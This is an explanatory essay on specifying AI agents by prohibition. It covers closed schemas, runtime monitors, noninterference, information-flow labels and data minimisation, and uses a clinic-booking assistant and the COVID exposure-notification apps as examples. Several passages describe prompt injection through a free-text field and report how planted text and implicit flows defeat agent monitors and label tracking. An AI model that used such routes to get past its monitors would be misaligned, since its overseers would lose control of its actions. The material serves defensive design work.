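# Specifying AI Infrastructure by Prohibition: Excluded Fields, Forbidden Inferences and Non-Compliance Clauses

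## What it means to specify a system by what it must not do

A specification describes a system in writing, precisely enough that one group can build from it and another can test the result against it. Its basic unit is the requirement. The *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), defines a requirement as an agreed obligation for a system to perform some function or possess some quality within stated constraints. Most requirements are positive, meaning they state what the system must do, such as book an appointment or answer within two seconds. A tester checks a positive requirement by asking the system to do the thing and seeing whether it does.

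A negative specification describes a system by what it must not receive, deduce, store or do. Such a prohibition is harder to test than an ability like booking, which one successful booking demonstrates, because even a thousand conversations in which an assistant drew no conclusions about anyone's health do not show that it never will. INCOSE tells engineers to avoid the word "not" in requirements because it implies "not ever", which nobody can verify in a finite time. One of its examples, "shall not contain mercury", would take infinitely precise measurement to check and may miss the real concern, which could be toxic materials in general. INCOSE suggests instead limiting exposure to metallic mercury to 0.025 milligrams per cubic metre over eight hours.

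As an exception, INCOSE allows the requirement that a product "shall not be red" once someone has stated which shades count as red, because an inspector can then look and decide. Some prohibitions on AI systems can be checked this way, but others are closer to the mercury example.

### The three parts

A negative specification for an AI system can contain three kinds of provision. An *excluded field* is a kind of data that a schema or rule deliberately leaves out, so that the system should never receive it. (A *schema* is a machine-readable list of the fields a message may contain and the type of each, such as a date, a number or text.) A *forbidden inference* is a conclusion about a person that the system must not draw, record or act on, even if its data would support it. A *non-compliance clause* states that an implementation does not conform if it does a named thing, and may or may not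 attach a penalty.

Inference needs its own rule because people can learn a fact that no field contained. *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (Saltzer, 1974) describes an example from Multics, a shared computer system at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Users could attach to each file a list of the people allowed to open it, and the system at first warned anyone who typed the name of a nonexistent person. The designers soon saw that the warning, or its absence, revealed whether someone was a registered user, so they removed the check. Anyone could have used it to reconstruct the unreleased list of users by trying one name at a time.

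### A clinic-booking assistant

Suppose a group of clinics lets patients book appointments through an AI assistant. The assistant is an *agent*, a language model that acts through software. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in such systems, describes the basic loop: the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished the task. To book an appointment, the assistant sends a *tool call*, a structured request to an outside program, in this case the clinics' scheduling system. The specification for that call reads as follows.

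| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted fields | clinic; service (one of 12 values); time slot; age band; an optional "notes" string |
| Excluded fields | name, address, diagnosis |
| Forbidden inference | no implementation may infer a patient's health conditions |
| Non-compliance clause | an implementation that receives an excluded field or infers a health condition does not comply |

One of the specification's two weak points is that the permitted data can support a forbidden conclusion. If one of the 12 services is a diabetic eye check, anyone can infer that the patient has diabetes without a diagnosis field.

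The other weak point is "notes", a *free-text field*. It accepts any string, so a patient can type a name, an address and a full medical history into it without breaking the schema. An attacker can also use it for *prompt injection*, which means planting text in data that a model reads to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. For example, a note might contain an instruction to copy the day's bookings to an outside address.

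The schema also covers only part of the assistant, so a tool call can comply with it while a diagnosis remains in the assistant's memory. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a filter on the final answer could protect privacy when a model only answered questions. An agent handles sensitive data in many other places, including the queries it writes, the rows it retrieves, the memory it keeps between sessions and the messages it sends to other agents.

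### Allow-lists and deny-lists

An *allow-list* permits only what is on it, while a *deny-list* permits everything except what is on it. The excluded fields in the table look like a deny-list because they name three things to keep out. Whether they work as one depends on how the engineer writes the schema.

JSON is a common text format for exchanging data between programs, and JSON Schema is a language for describing what a JSON message may look like. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft for an internet standard, treats a schema as a set of rules for accepting or rejecting every possible input. A program called a validator applies these rules. According to the language's reference documentation, JSON Schema's *object*, a message may by default contain fields that the schema never mentions. An engineer who only lists the five booking fields has therefore not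 excluded any others, and a message with a sixth field called "diagnosis" passes. The setting `additionalProperties: false` closes the schema to extra fields. In the documentation's example, the schema lists a number, a street name and a street type, and closing it makes an address with an extra "direction" field invalid.

In symbols, let *P* be the set of permitted fields, *D* the set of denied fields and *F*(*m*) the set of fields in a message *m*. The two kinds of list apply different tests:

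- closed schema: accept *m* only if *F*(*m*) ⊆ *P*, and every value has the right type;
- deny-list: accept *m* whenever *F*(*m*) ∩ *D* = ∅.

The deny-list of name, address and diagnosis lets through a message with a field called "phone" or "patient_name", because neither label is on the list. The closed schema rejects both fields, even if its author never thought of either. It lists only what a message may contain, and so prohibits everything else. In INCOSE's terms, this is a "not" that someone can verify, because a validator can check each message against a finite list.

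Naming the excluded fields then adds nothing for the validator, but it helps people who later change the schema. A developer who wants to add a diagnosis field next year will find a written statement that the field was left out deliberately.

A closed schema checks only labels and types, so if "clinic" is a plain string, someone can put a home address in it. Fixed lists of values prevent this. With 4 clinics, 12 services, 100 time slots and 6 age bands, there are 28,800 possible messages, few enough for a reviewer to generate and inspect every one. If the schema also allows a 500-character note, using the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, there are more than 10^988 possible notes.

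The argument for allow-lists is that their mistakes are easier to notice. Saltzer's first design principle for Multics was to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person complains, while a mistake in one that excludes tends to let in someone who shouldn't have access, which may go unnoticed. At the clinic, bookings fail on the first morning if the engineer forgets to permit "age band", but if the engineer forgets to deny "phone", the system may pass on phone numbers for years before anyone checks.

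Multics itself did not keep strictly to the principle. A project leader could write one entry denying access to Smith and another admitting every other member of the project. Saltzer concedes in a footnote that this violates the principle, but defends it as less clumsy than listing every member except Smith. People still use deny-lists largely because they are much shorter to write when the permitted set is large and the exception is small.

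"Do not infer health conditions" is also a deny-list, and a harder one. The denied items are conclusions, such as that a patient has diabetes, is pregnant, takes a blood thinner or is recovering from an operation. Nobody can list them all, and each can be paraphrased in countless ways. There is also no obvious message to inspect. Dusseault and colleagues require that a validator's result depend only on the schema and the input, so by definition the validator cannot check what an assistant concludes after a message has passed. An engineer could put an allow-list on the assistant's outputs, permitting it to record only a booking and its time. That would catch a conclusion written into the record, but not one that only influenced which slot the assistant offered.

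*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues the contrary view, that negative constraints are easier to handle than positive preferences because they are discrete, independent, verifiable and stable. On this account, someone could in principle list them all, and each addition narrows what a model may say. The argument is convincing for some of the paper's examples, such as a response that breaks a required format. It is weaker for "revealing private information", which the paper includes in a finite list of prohibited behaviours, because whether a sentence reveals something private depends on who reads it and what they already know. For example, "See you at the eye clinic on Tuesday" tells the patient nothing new but may reveal the medical appointment to their employer.

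The difference between the two kinds of prohibition also appears when developers write "cannot" in place of "must not". *Must not* states an obligation, which a system may or may not meet, while *cannot* makes a factual claim about the system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) covers safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and includes the sample claim "System X cannot retrieve or deduce information outside the approved knowledge base." The paper distinguishes limits that come from design choices, such as switching off a tool or a network connection, from limits that rest on a model's assumed inability or its habit of refusing. Cutting off access can make "cannot retrieve" true, but no comparable switch exists for "deduce", so that part of the claim depends on assumptions about the model.

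Even as an obligation, "must not infer" doesn't specify what is prohibited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) sorts legal prohibitions by whether they target a capability, a use or a harmful outcome. Capability prohibitions call for evaluation before release, use prohibitions for enforcement against the people who break them, and outcome prohibitions for incident reporting and liability. The clinic's rule could mean that the model must be unable to infer who has diabetes, that the clinics must never use it to do so, or that no patient may be harmed by such an inference. An auditor would need to know which meaning applies before starting work.

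### Where the approach comes from

Much of the reasoning comes from computer security. Saltzer's principles for Multics include basing access on permission rather than exclusion, and also *least privilege*: every program and privileged user should operate with the least privilege needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from accidents and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Saltzer compares it to the military rule of "need-to-know". In the booking assistant, a program that needs only a slot and a service should not hold a diagnosis.

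Capability-based security applies the same idea to how programs gain access. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a capability as an unforgeable ticket proving that its holder may use the object named on it. A program without the ticket has no access, so nobody has to list the objects it must not touch. However, this makes access harder to audit. Saltzer describes an earlier system, CTSS, in which users shared files through links that amounted to capabilities. To find out who could open a given file, an auditor had to search every directory in the system.

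Privacy regulators also arrived at similar ideas. Fordham University's *Privacy by Design* traces the term to a framework that Ann Cavoukian set out in the mid-1990s, when she was Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. The framework asks designers to build privacy into a system from the start. Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design* reports that privacy commissioners later passed a resolution encouraging organisations to adopt the framework by default, and that the US Federal Trade Commission recognised it in 2012 as one of three recommended practices for protecting online privacy.

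Privacy as the default setting is the framework's closest principle to a negative specification. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, Cavoukian asks designers to collect only the strict minimum of personal information, to begin with interactions that identify nobody, and to destroy data once it has served its purpose. Collecting, using and sharing only the personal data needed for a stated purpose is called *data minimisation*, and data-protection law has since made it binding in many places.

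Cavoukian also insists that privacy need not reduce functionality, and rejects most trade-offs between the two as unnecessary. Lahjouji and Colaco argue instead that the more an agent withholds, the less useful its answers become. The clinic example supports their view, because an assistant that knows nothing of a patient's condition cannot suggest the longer appointment the condition calls for.

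### Whether by-design frameworks omit prohibitions

One complaint about by-design frameworks is that they tell designers what to do but leave out what a system must not do. *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection* (Moraes, 2026), a paper from a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, criticises "ethics by design", the practice of building ethical principles into technology during development, on different grounds. Moraes argues that ethics by design specifies what developers should do but not *how* they should do it, which leaves room for inconsistent application and for companies that invoke values without acting on them. Moraes also lists five limitations, none of which is a lack of prohibitions: a weak link to fundamental rights, conflicting ethical theories, no enforcement, no authority to close a dispute, and no procedure for balancing values that clash.

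The complaint also doesn't fit Cavoukian's text very well. Limiting collection to what a purpose requires prohibits collecting anything else, just as a closed schema does. But the principles give no list and leave each organisation to decide which data its purpose requires, so an outsider has nothing definite to check a system against. Moraes's point about enforcement reveals another gap, which a non-compliance clause only partly fills. The clause defines what counts as a breach, but someone still has to detect the breach and act on it.

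Moraes discusses a case that suggests what an explicit exclusion might add. The Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefit claims with a risk-classification system that treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of risk. The authority wrongly reclaimed benefits, and tens of thousands of families suffered severe financial hardship. For a similar hypothetical system, Moraes expects ethics by design to encourage "bias-aware data selection" and internal testing for discrimination. An excluded field is a more direct rule because it bars the risk model from receiving nationality, and an inspector could confirm that from the schema alone.

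However, the blunt rule can make discrimination harder to detect. Almada (2023) notes in *Regulating Machine Learning by Design* that minimising personal data can obstruct the statistical analysis needed to find it. An authority that held no data on nationality would struggle to show whether its system still disadvantaged foreign nationals through another field, such as postcode. A workable exclusion would have to keep nationality out of the risk model while letting a separate auditor see it.

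Almada also offers a way to tell which prohibitions suit this treatment, since rules that designers must build into software work best when they can be written as "if–then" statements in code. A programmer can easily code "If a message contains a field outside the list, reject it." "If the assistant has inferred a health condition, stop it" is harder because there is no obvious way to compute whether the assistant has made that inference.

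## Which prohibitions a monitor can enforce

Computer-security theory explains why some prohibitions are easy to turn into code and others are not. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) concerns *monitors*, programs that check each action another program is about to take and stop that program if the action would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. In an AI agent, a monitor usually sits between the model and its tools and checks each tool call.

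### Safety properties

A *run* is the sequence of actions a system takes from start to finish, or forever if it never finishes. Schneider shows that a rule must meet three conditions before a monitor can enforce it:

1. The rule judges each run separately, because the monitor observes only the run in progress.
2. Later actions cannot excuse a violation, because the monitor cannot foresee them and the run might end before they happen.
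3. Every violation shows after a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to intervene at some point.

A rule that meets all three is a *safety property*. Formally, a set *S* of permitted runs is a safety property if every run outside *S* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *S*. Writing σ[..*i*] for the first *i* steps of a run σ:

σ ∉ *S* ⇒ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *S*

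"The assistant must never send anything after reading a patient's file" is a safety property. The first send after a read breaks the rule, and nothing the assistant does later can repair it. "Every patient who asks for an appointment eventually gets a reply" is instead a *liveness property*. No finite part of a run can break this rule, because the reply could still arrive however long the patient has waited.

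Schneider represents a safety property as a *security automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. If the automaton has no move for the next action, the monitor stops the run. The patient-file rule needs two states:

| Current state | Assistant reads a patient file | Assistant sends something | Any other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| File not read (start) | allow; move to "file read" | allow | allow |
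| File read | allow | **stop the run** | allow |

Suppose the assistant checks the calendar, sends the patient a greeting, reads the patient's file and then tries to send a booking. The monitor allows the first three actions and stops the fourth. It only needs to record whether the assistant has read a file, not interpret what the file contains.

The monitor does need to recognise every read and every send. Schneider warns that a system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that the rule's author must find them all. An agent's tools can make this easy or hard. *Tether* (2026) considers a rule against uploading any file that was copied from a protected file and has not been rewritten since. A policy can state this rule directly when the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files. If the agent instead has one general tool that runs typed commands,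 the monitor receives only the text of each command, so the policy can only approximate the rule.

Developers already apply such monitors to language-model agents. The system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), for example, rejects a tool call that requires a prior login if the agent hasn't called the login tool. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's result to agents. If a monitor always gets correct answers about each action, it can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can represent, except a rule that permits no run at all. One of Ray's examples is a daily limit on payments to any one recipient, which needs only a running total. Another, a ban on emailing personal information to anyone outside an approved list, is also a safety property, but a fallible judge has to decide whether an email contains personal information, so the guarantee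 depends on the judge's accuracy. The clinic's "notes" field has the same problem.

A monitor also depends on what the system records. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five general rules to recorded agent runs, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which attackers try to hijack agents through prompt injection. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks but also 29.3% of the harmless runs. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky action, as a list of keywords would have.

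More informative rules need a history that attackers cannot write into. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a check on where the information in a tool call came from. One planted line of text defeated it in 94–99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each item to the lookup that produced it fixed this weakness without causing more false alarms.

### Actions a monitor can only observe, and actions it can delay

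Schneider's three conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because some safety properties concern events that no monitor can stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this by watching the clock and blocking logins.
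- The system must deliver what a user requests within three time units. A monitor cannot enforce this, because the violation happens when the clock advances, and stopping the system doesn't stop the clock.

"The assistant must not infer a health condition" and "The assistant must not write to the diagnosis field" are both safety properties in the ordinary sense. Only the second meets Basin and colleagues' stricter definition, which also requires that a violation come about through an action the monitor can prevent. A monitor on tool calls can block a write to the field, because writing is a tool call, but it can neither prevent nor observe a conclusion that the model draws internally.

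Other monitors can do more than stop a run. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. Suppose the clinics require an audit entry in any session that changes a patient's record. This isn't a safety property, because a session that has changed a record without an audit entry may still add one later. A monitor that can only stop the assistant must either block the first change, even in legitimate sessions, or allow it and risk the entry never appearing. An edit automaton can hold back the changes, let the assistant continue as though they had gone through, and release them once the audit entry appears. Database transactions use a similar method.

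The method fails when the outside world has to respond. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for a real reply and then decide against sending it. Many of an agent's tool calls are like this. Ray proves that a monitor that must decide on each irreversible action before it happens can enforce strictly fewer rules than an edit automaton. Such a monitor cannot guarantee, for example, that a confirmation follows every payment, because it cannot take back a payment it has allowed. Both kinds of monitor observe only one run at a time.

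### Why secrecy involves more than one run

Now suppose the clinics want a different rule, under which someone who sees the bookings must learn nothing from them about the contents of the patient's file. Suppose also that two patients make the same request on the same day, when the same slots are free.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Request | North clinic, eye test, age 60–69 | North clinic, eye test, age 60–69 |
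| Diagnosis in the patient's file | diabetes | none |
| Booking sent | Tuesday, 9:00 | Tuesday, 14:00 |

Both bookings fit the closed schema, and neither mentions diabetes. However, an observer who knows that the assistant gives early slots to patients with diabetes can infer the diagnosis from the appointment time. Neither run breaks the rule by itself. An assistant that gave everyone the 9:00 slot could also produce run A, and its bookings would reveal nothing about diabetes. Whether run A is acceptable therefore depends on what the assistant would have done with a different file, which a monitor watching run A cannot observe.

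The standard name for this kind of rule is *noninterference*. It goes back to Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), which dealt with users who hold different security clearances. On their definition, deleting every command from the highly cleared users must leave what the others observe unchanged. A common modern version compares pairs of runs. If *T* is the set of all runs a system can produce, then:

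for all *t*, *t*′ in *T*: if the public inputs of *t* and *t*′ are equal, their public outputs are equal

Runs A and B break this condition together. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) calls such rules *hyperproperties*. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by all the runs it can produce, so it can restrict how runs relate to each other, as secrecy requires.

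Some hyperproperties can still be checked from finite evidence. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule *k-safety* if at most *k* partial runs are enough to expose any violation. The pairwise version of noninterference is a 2-safety rule for systems that take an input and return an output. A tester can run two copies of the assistant with the same request but different diagnoses and compare the bookings, which turns the secrecy rule into an ordinary safety property of the pair. Other leaks take more runs to detect. If a system splits a secret into ten shares and reveals one share per run, a monitor has to compare all ten runs to find the leak, and one that starts afresh each time would allow every run.

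Language models complicate the comparison because they can answer the same request differently each time. A suitable definition therefore compares the probabilities of each output, which calls for statistical testing of many runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for a programming language in which agents' data carries secrecy and trust labels. The proof does not cover leaks through whether a program finishes. *PACE* (2026) proposes another way of controlling tool calls. It uses probabilistic noninterference only as a point of comparison and does not claim to achieve it. It points out that comparing pairs of runs requires an adequate model of the agent's behavior, including how the agent chooses its inputs.

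Complete noninterference is also too strict for many useful systems. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) notes that even a password checker violates it, since rejecting a guess reveals that it was wrong. A more realistic rule limits how much information can leak.

In another respect, noninterference is too weak to replace a ban on an inference. It prevents the secret diagnosis from influencing the booking but allows the booking to depend on public inputs that reveal the same diagnosis. An assistant that books a diabetic eye check on request, without opening the file, satisfies noninterference even though the booking reveals the diagnosis.

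### What label tracking enforces in an agent

*Information-flow control* is a practical way to approximate secrecy rules at run time. The system labels data by how secret or trustworthy it is, passes the labels on to anything derived from that data, and checks them before the data leaves. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft research system that does this for language-model agents, and shows that this kind of tracking can enforce a combination of safety properties and *explicit secrecy*, a weaker form of secrecy.

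Explicit secrecy prevents secret values from passing directly into public outputs. To test a run for it, keep the exact sequence of steps the system took and repeat those steps on data that differs only in its secret parts. If *g* is the combined effect of the steps on the stored data, and *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂ means that two sets of data look the same to the public, the condition is:

if *d*₁ =ₗ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ₗ *g*(*d*₂)

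A step that copies the diagnosis into a booking fails the test, because a different diagnosis would produce a different booking. But the test holds the steps fixed, so it misses anything revealed by which steps the system took. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues illustrate this kind of leak, called an *implicit flow*, in *Explicit Secrecy* with a program that outputs 1 if a secret number is zero and 2 otherwise. The program never copies the secret, so each branch passes the test, but the output reveals whether the number was zero.

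The basic version of FIDES gives everything the model writes the labels of everything the model has read, so if the model reads a patient's file and then chooses the 9:00 slot, "9:00" itself counts as secret, and a policy can stop the booking. The choice and order of tool calls can still leak information. Suppose the assistant opens the diabetes nurse's calendar only for patients whose files mention diabetes. The request contains no patient data, so a check on its contents would not stop it, but anyone who can see which tools the assistant used learns the diagnosis. Costa and colleagues also exclude leaks through timing and the length of network messages.

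They accept these gaps because full noninterference would essentially forbid any tool call with publicly visible effects after any call that might have read secret data. The two-state automaton for the patient-file rule imposes almost exactly this restriction, since it would stop the assistant from booking anything once it had opened a file. Schneider observes that a monitor can prevent information flow only indirectly, by enforcing a stricter rule that also blocks harmless runs.

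Schoepe and colleagues show that neither explicit secrecy nor noninterference implies the other, so explicit secrecy isn't just a relaxed version of noninterference. For example, a program that prints a secret number if the number is zero, and prints 0 otherwise, always prints 0. It reveals nothing and so satisfies noninterference, but it fails explicit secrecy because one of its branches copies the secret to the output.

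Trust labels have similar gaps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines CaMeL, a design in which an agent's plan runs as a program that tracks labels. Suppose the plan sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" if an incoming email asks for that. When the email doesn't ask, the change never runs, and "urgent" can keep its trusted label even though its value depended on an untrusted email. The paper's extension of CaMeL to several agents has the same problem, and it also lets untrusted data influence which branch of a plan the agents follow.

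It is less clear how much implicit flows matter in practice. Staicu, Schoepe and colleagues (2019) studied JavaScript code and found that tracking direct flows alone was enough for most of the security problems they examined. But some privacy-related code did require tracking implicit flows, and the clinic's rule is about privacy. Reading a medical file can also change an agent's behavior in many more ways than it could change a typical script's.

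### Whether prohibitions combine better than capabilities

One argument for specifying systems by prohibition is that prohibitions are easier to combine than capabilities, which is true of safety properties. A run that breaks a combination of two safety properties must break at least one of them after a finite number of steps, so the combination is also a safety property. Schneider shows how to build a single automaton that rejects a run whenever any automaton in a collection would. Different teams can therefore write separate rules and enforce them in separate parts of a system. Adding a restriction only removes possible runs, so it cannot cause a violation of an existing safety property.

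Capabilities can't always be combined. An assistant may be able to offer each caller the earliest slot or keep that slot free for emergencies, but not both. *Decoupled Planning for Multiple Omega-Regular Objectives* (2026) studies agents that pursue separate goals in a shared environment. Each agent can enforce the safety part of its own goal by blocking the others' moves, but the proof needs the extra assumption that any history that leaves each goal achievable separately also leaves all of them achievable together.

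Not every prohibition has this advantage. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, choosing unpredictably. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so it satisfies a secrecy rule about possible outputs. If a new restriction removes the first two choices, the system always outputs the secret and breaks the rule. The pairwise form of noninterference still holds when runs are removed, but a monitor can break it by stopping runs selectively. If a monitor blocks bookings only for patients with diabetes, the refusal reveals the diagnosis, much as the missing warning in Multics revealed who was a registered user.

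Exceptions added later can also cause problems. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) considers a conference that must avoid conflicts of interest, keep reviews confidential and control who may delegate work. It finds that an override rule can be consistent with each requirement separately but not with all of them together, so checking them one at a time isn't enough.

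The more serious objection is that a system can satisfy any set of safety properties by doing nothing. Ligatti and colleagues prove that every safety property a monitor can soundly enforce permits the empty run, in which no action happens. Because the empty run satisfies all of these properties, they never contradict one another. The clinic's specification never requires the assistant to book an appointment, so a switched-off assistant complies with it. Statistical guarantees have the same weakness. Ray notes that a monitor can meet a limit on missed violations by blocking every action.

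A useful specification therefore needs at least one positive requirement, which a monitor may be unable to enforce. In one of Schneider's examples, after a customer pays for a service, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering it, but cannot stop the seller from halting without delivering.

Positive requirements can also contradict prohibitions. Suppose the clinics ask for longer appointments for patients with diabetes and also require that bookings reveal nothing about anyone's diagnosis. No assistant can do both, because the first rule makes the booking depend on the diagnosis and the second forbids that. The clinics would have to relax one of the rules, perhaps by letting only the scheduling staff see the appointment length. Engineers can look for such contradictions before building anything. *Checking Satisfiability of Hyperproperties using First-Order Logic*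 (2025) presents a tool that tests whether any system could meet a set of requirements, including cases where secrecy rules conflict with what the system is supposed to do.

Compatible requirements can still interfere with each other in practice. In Kekatos and colleagues' banking tests, the general rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because ordinary banking consists largely of the same kinds of payments that attackers want to make. Better rules would reduce the false alarms, but not always to zero. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proves that when no algorithm can decide in every case whether a call is acceptable, any automatic check that blocks every bad call must also block some good ones.

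However, blocking an action doesn't always make an agent less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks before tool calls can raise the share of tasks an agent completes, because they prevent mistakes that would silently corrupt its data and make the task impossible to finish. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026) blocks tool calls that break the rules and also gives the agent a pre-verified plan for completing the task another way.

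## Excluded fields and data minimisation

A monitor cannot observe what a model infers from the data it reads, so withholding the data is often safer. European data-protection law makes this a general duty.

### The legal rule

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Article 25 requires the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, to build this principle into its systems, when planning the processing and while carrying it out. By default, those systems may process only the data needed for each specific purpose. This limit covers how much data the controller collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps it and who can access it. A clinic that collects only permitted fields can still break the rule,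 for example by keeping old bookings for years without a reason.

Like Cavoukian's principles, the law doesn't list permitted data. The word "adequate" sets a lower limit, so a clinic shouldn't leave out a patient's need for an interpreter if the appointment would fail without one. The upper limit depends on how the organisation words its purpose. Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, observe that companies tend to define purposes broadly, for example as "improving services", and propose measuring necessity against the task the user requested. A clinic could justify keeping almost every conversation for "improving services", but very little for booking an eye test on Tuesday.

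### Ways to keep a field out

Even with a closed schema, a validator on the clinics' server can reject a message only after it arrives. By then a diagnosis has crossed the network, and the server may copy it into an error log. To stop the diagnosis from being sent, an engineer also has to run the check on the sender's side. Some programs silently delete unknown fields and accept the rest of the message. This keeps bookings working, but nobody learns that the sender is passing on too much.

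Another method replaces a record with a single fact. A shop that sells alcohol needs to know that a customer is over 18, but an identity card also shows a name, an address and a date of birth. A digital credential can separate them:

1. An authority that already knows the date of birth creates a separate field stating "over 18: yes". It adds a random number to each field and computes a *hash* of the two together, a short code that nobody can feasibly reverse.
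2. The authority signs the list of hashes and sends it to the customer's phone with the fields and random numbers.
3. In the shop, the phone reveals the signed list, the "over 18" field and that field's random number.
4. The shop recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the signature.

Without the random numbers, the shop could work out the date of birth by hashing every possible date and seeing which result was in the list. There are only about 40,000 possible dates for people under 110.

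If the phone shows the same signed list everywhere, two shops can still compare records and recognise the same customer. Single-use credentials prevent this, as do *zero-knowledge proofs*, which prove to the shop that a valid signature exists without showing it. A shop can also work out a customer's exact age, anywhere from 0 to 127, by asking seven yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range.

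A system can also process data on the user's own device and send out only the result. Kochar and colleagues point out that users can inspect their own computer to confirm that an agent running on it kept nothing, but have to trust the company if the agent runs on its servers. In October 2026 Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation of 30 AI products and found that several "temporary" chat modes still stored conversations, for 24 hours on Perplexity, 72 hours on Gemini and 30 days on Claude.

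### Exposure notification

The best-known system of this kind was a joint project by Apple and Google. In 2020 the two companies built a service that let phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Public health authorities wrote the apps, and the companies supplied the underlying technology. AppCensus' *Why Google Should Stop Logging Contact-Tracing Data*, an analysis by a company that tests apps for privacy problems, describes how it worked:

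1. Each phone generated a key every day and used it to derive random-looking identifiers. It broadcast these over Bluetooth and changed them about every 15 minutes.
2. Nearby phones stored the identifiers they received.
3. People who tested positive could upload their daily keys, which the health authority then published.
4. Every phone downloaded the published keys, recomputed the identifiers and looked for matches in its own records.

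Because the matching happened on the phone, the authority did not learn who had met whom. Some authorities wanted that information. *Apple and Google flex privacy muscles with blockage of English COVID contact-tracing* (Meyer, 2021) reports that Britain's National Health Service (NHS) at first planned its own app with a central database, which would have given it more options for analysis. Michael Veale, who worked on the design that inspired Apple and Google's, told a UK Parliament committee that this proposal amounted to collecting "a map of who saw whom in society", including people who were never infected or at risk. The NHS dropped the plan within months because its app kept going to sleep in the background, and only Apple and Google could fix that.

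The terms that Google (2020) set for health authorities on 4 May 2020 contain most of the elements of a negative specification:

| Kind of provision | What Google's terms required |
|---|---|
| Excluded fields | no request for location permission; no advertising ID; no access to keys or identifiers, except the keys of people who tested positive and consented |
| Forbidden inference | no use of the service to link specific individuals to one another |
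| Limits on use | COVID-19 response only, with no law enforcement or policing of quarantine |
| Limit on storage | no keeping of uploaded keys beyond 30 days |

Google could enforce the rule against location access more easily than the rule against linking individuals. An app has to ask the phone's operating system for location access, so Google could detect a breach by inspecting the app before publishing it. An authority that linked individuals would do so on its own servers, which Google could not inspect in the same way.

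The companies enforced the location rule in April 2021 by blocking an update to the NHS app for England and Wales. Users could already scan a code at a restaurant or shop door, and their phones kept a private list of these visits. The update would have invited infected users to upload the list, so that the system could alert other visitors without waiting for local officials to flag the venue. Uploading was optional, but the terms that 9to5Google quotes prohibited sharing location data from the phone with the health authority and made no exception for consent.

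Scotland avoided the conflict by putting venue check-ins in a separate app, which Meyer notes had been running since December 2020. The exclusion applied only to one interface, so a government could still collect the same kind of data elsewhere. Google's terms did, however, forbid authorities to combine exposure data with location data from another app.

The block also showed how much the rule depended on the companies' control of phones and app stores. The Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, supported the decision but said that the companies' power to overrule a government should cause concern. Google's terms made each authority solely responsible for complying with data-protection law, on the grounds that Google had no part in deciding why or how the app processed personal data. This claim is hard to reconcile with Google's veto over which data the app could collect.

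Information still leaked through a channel that the terms for health authorities did not cover. Android phones keep a system log, a running record that developers use to find faults. AppCensus found that Google's own software wrote every identifier the phone sent or received into this log. For received identifiers, it added the sending phone's current Bluetooth address. Ordinary apps cannot read the log, but many preinstalled apps can. On one Samsung model, 89 of the 131 preinstalled apps with special privileges had permission to read it.

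A company that collected a user's log could compare the identifiers with the published keys and learn whether the user had reported a positive test. It could work out who had been near whom if it had logs from many users, and it could reconstruct where people had been by looking up the Bluetooth addresses in existing location databases. iPhone users were exposed too, because nearby Android phones logged their identifiers.

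*Log* (Lyons, Gamba and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the problem in a test version of Canada's app. The app's log also contained more direct evidence, including a line recording that the user had agreed to share a diagnosis. Another line named a consent screen that opened only after someone entered a valid code for a positive test, so the log could reveal a positive result even without a field for test results.

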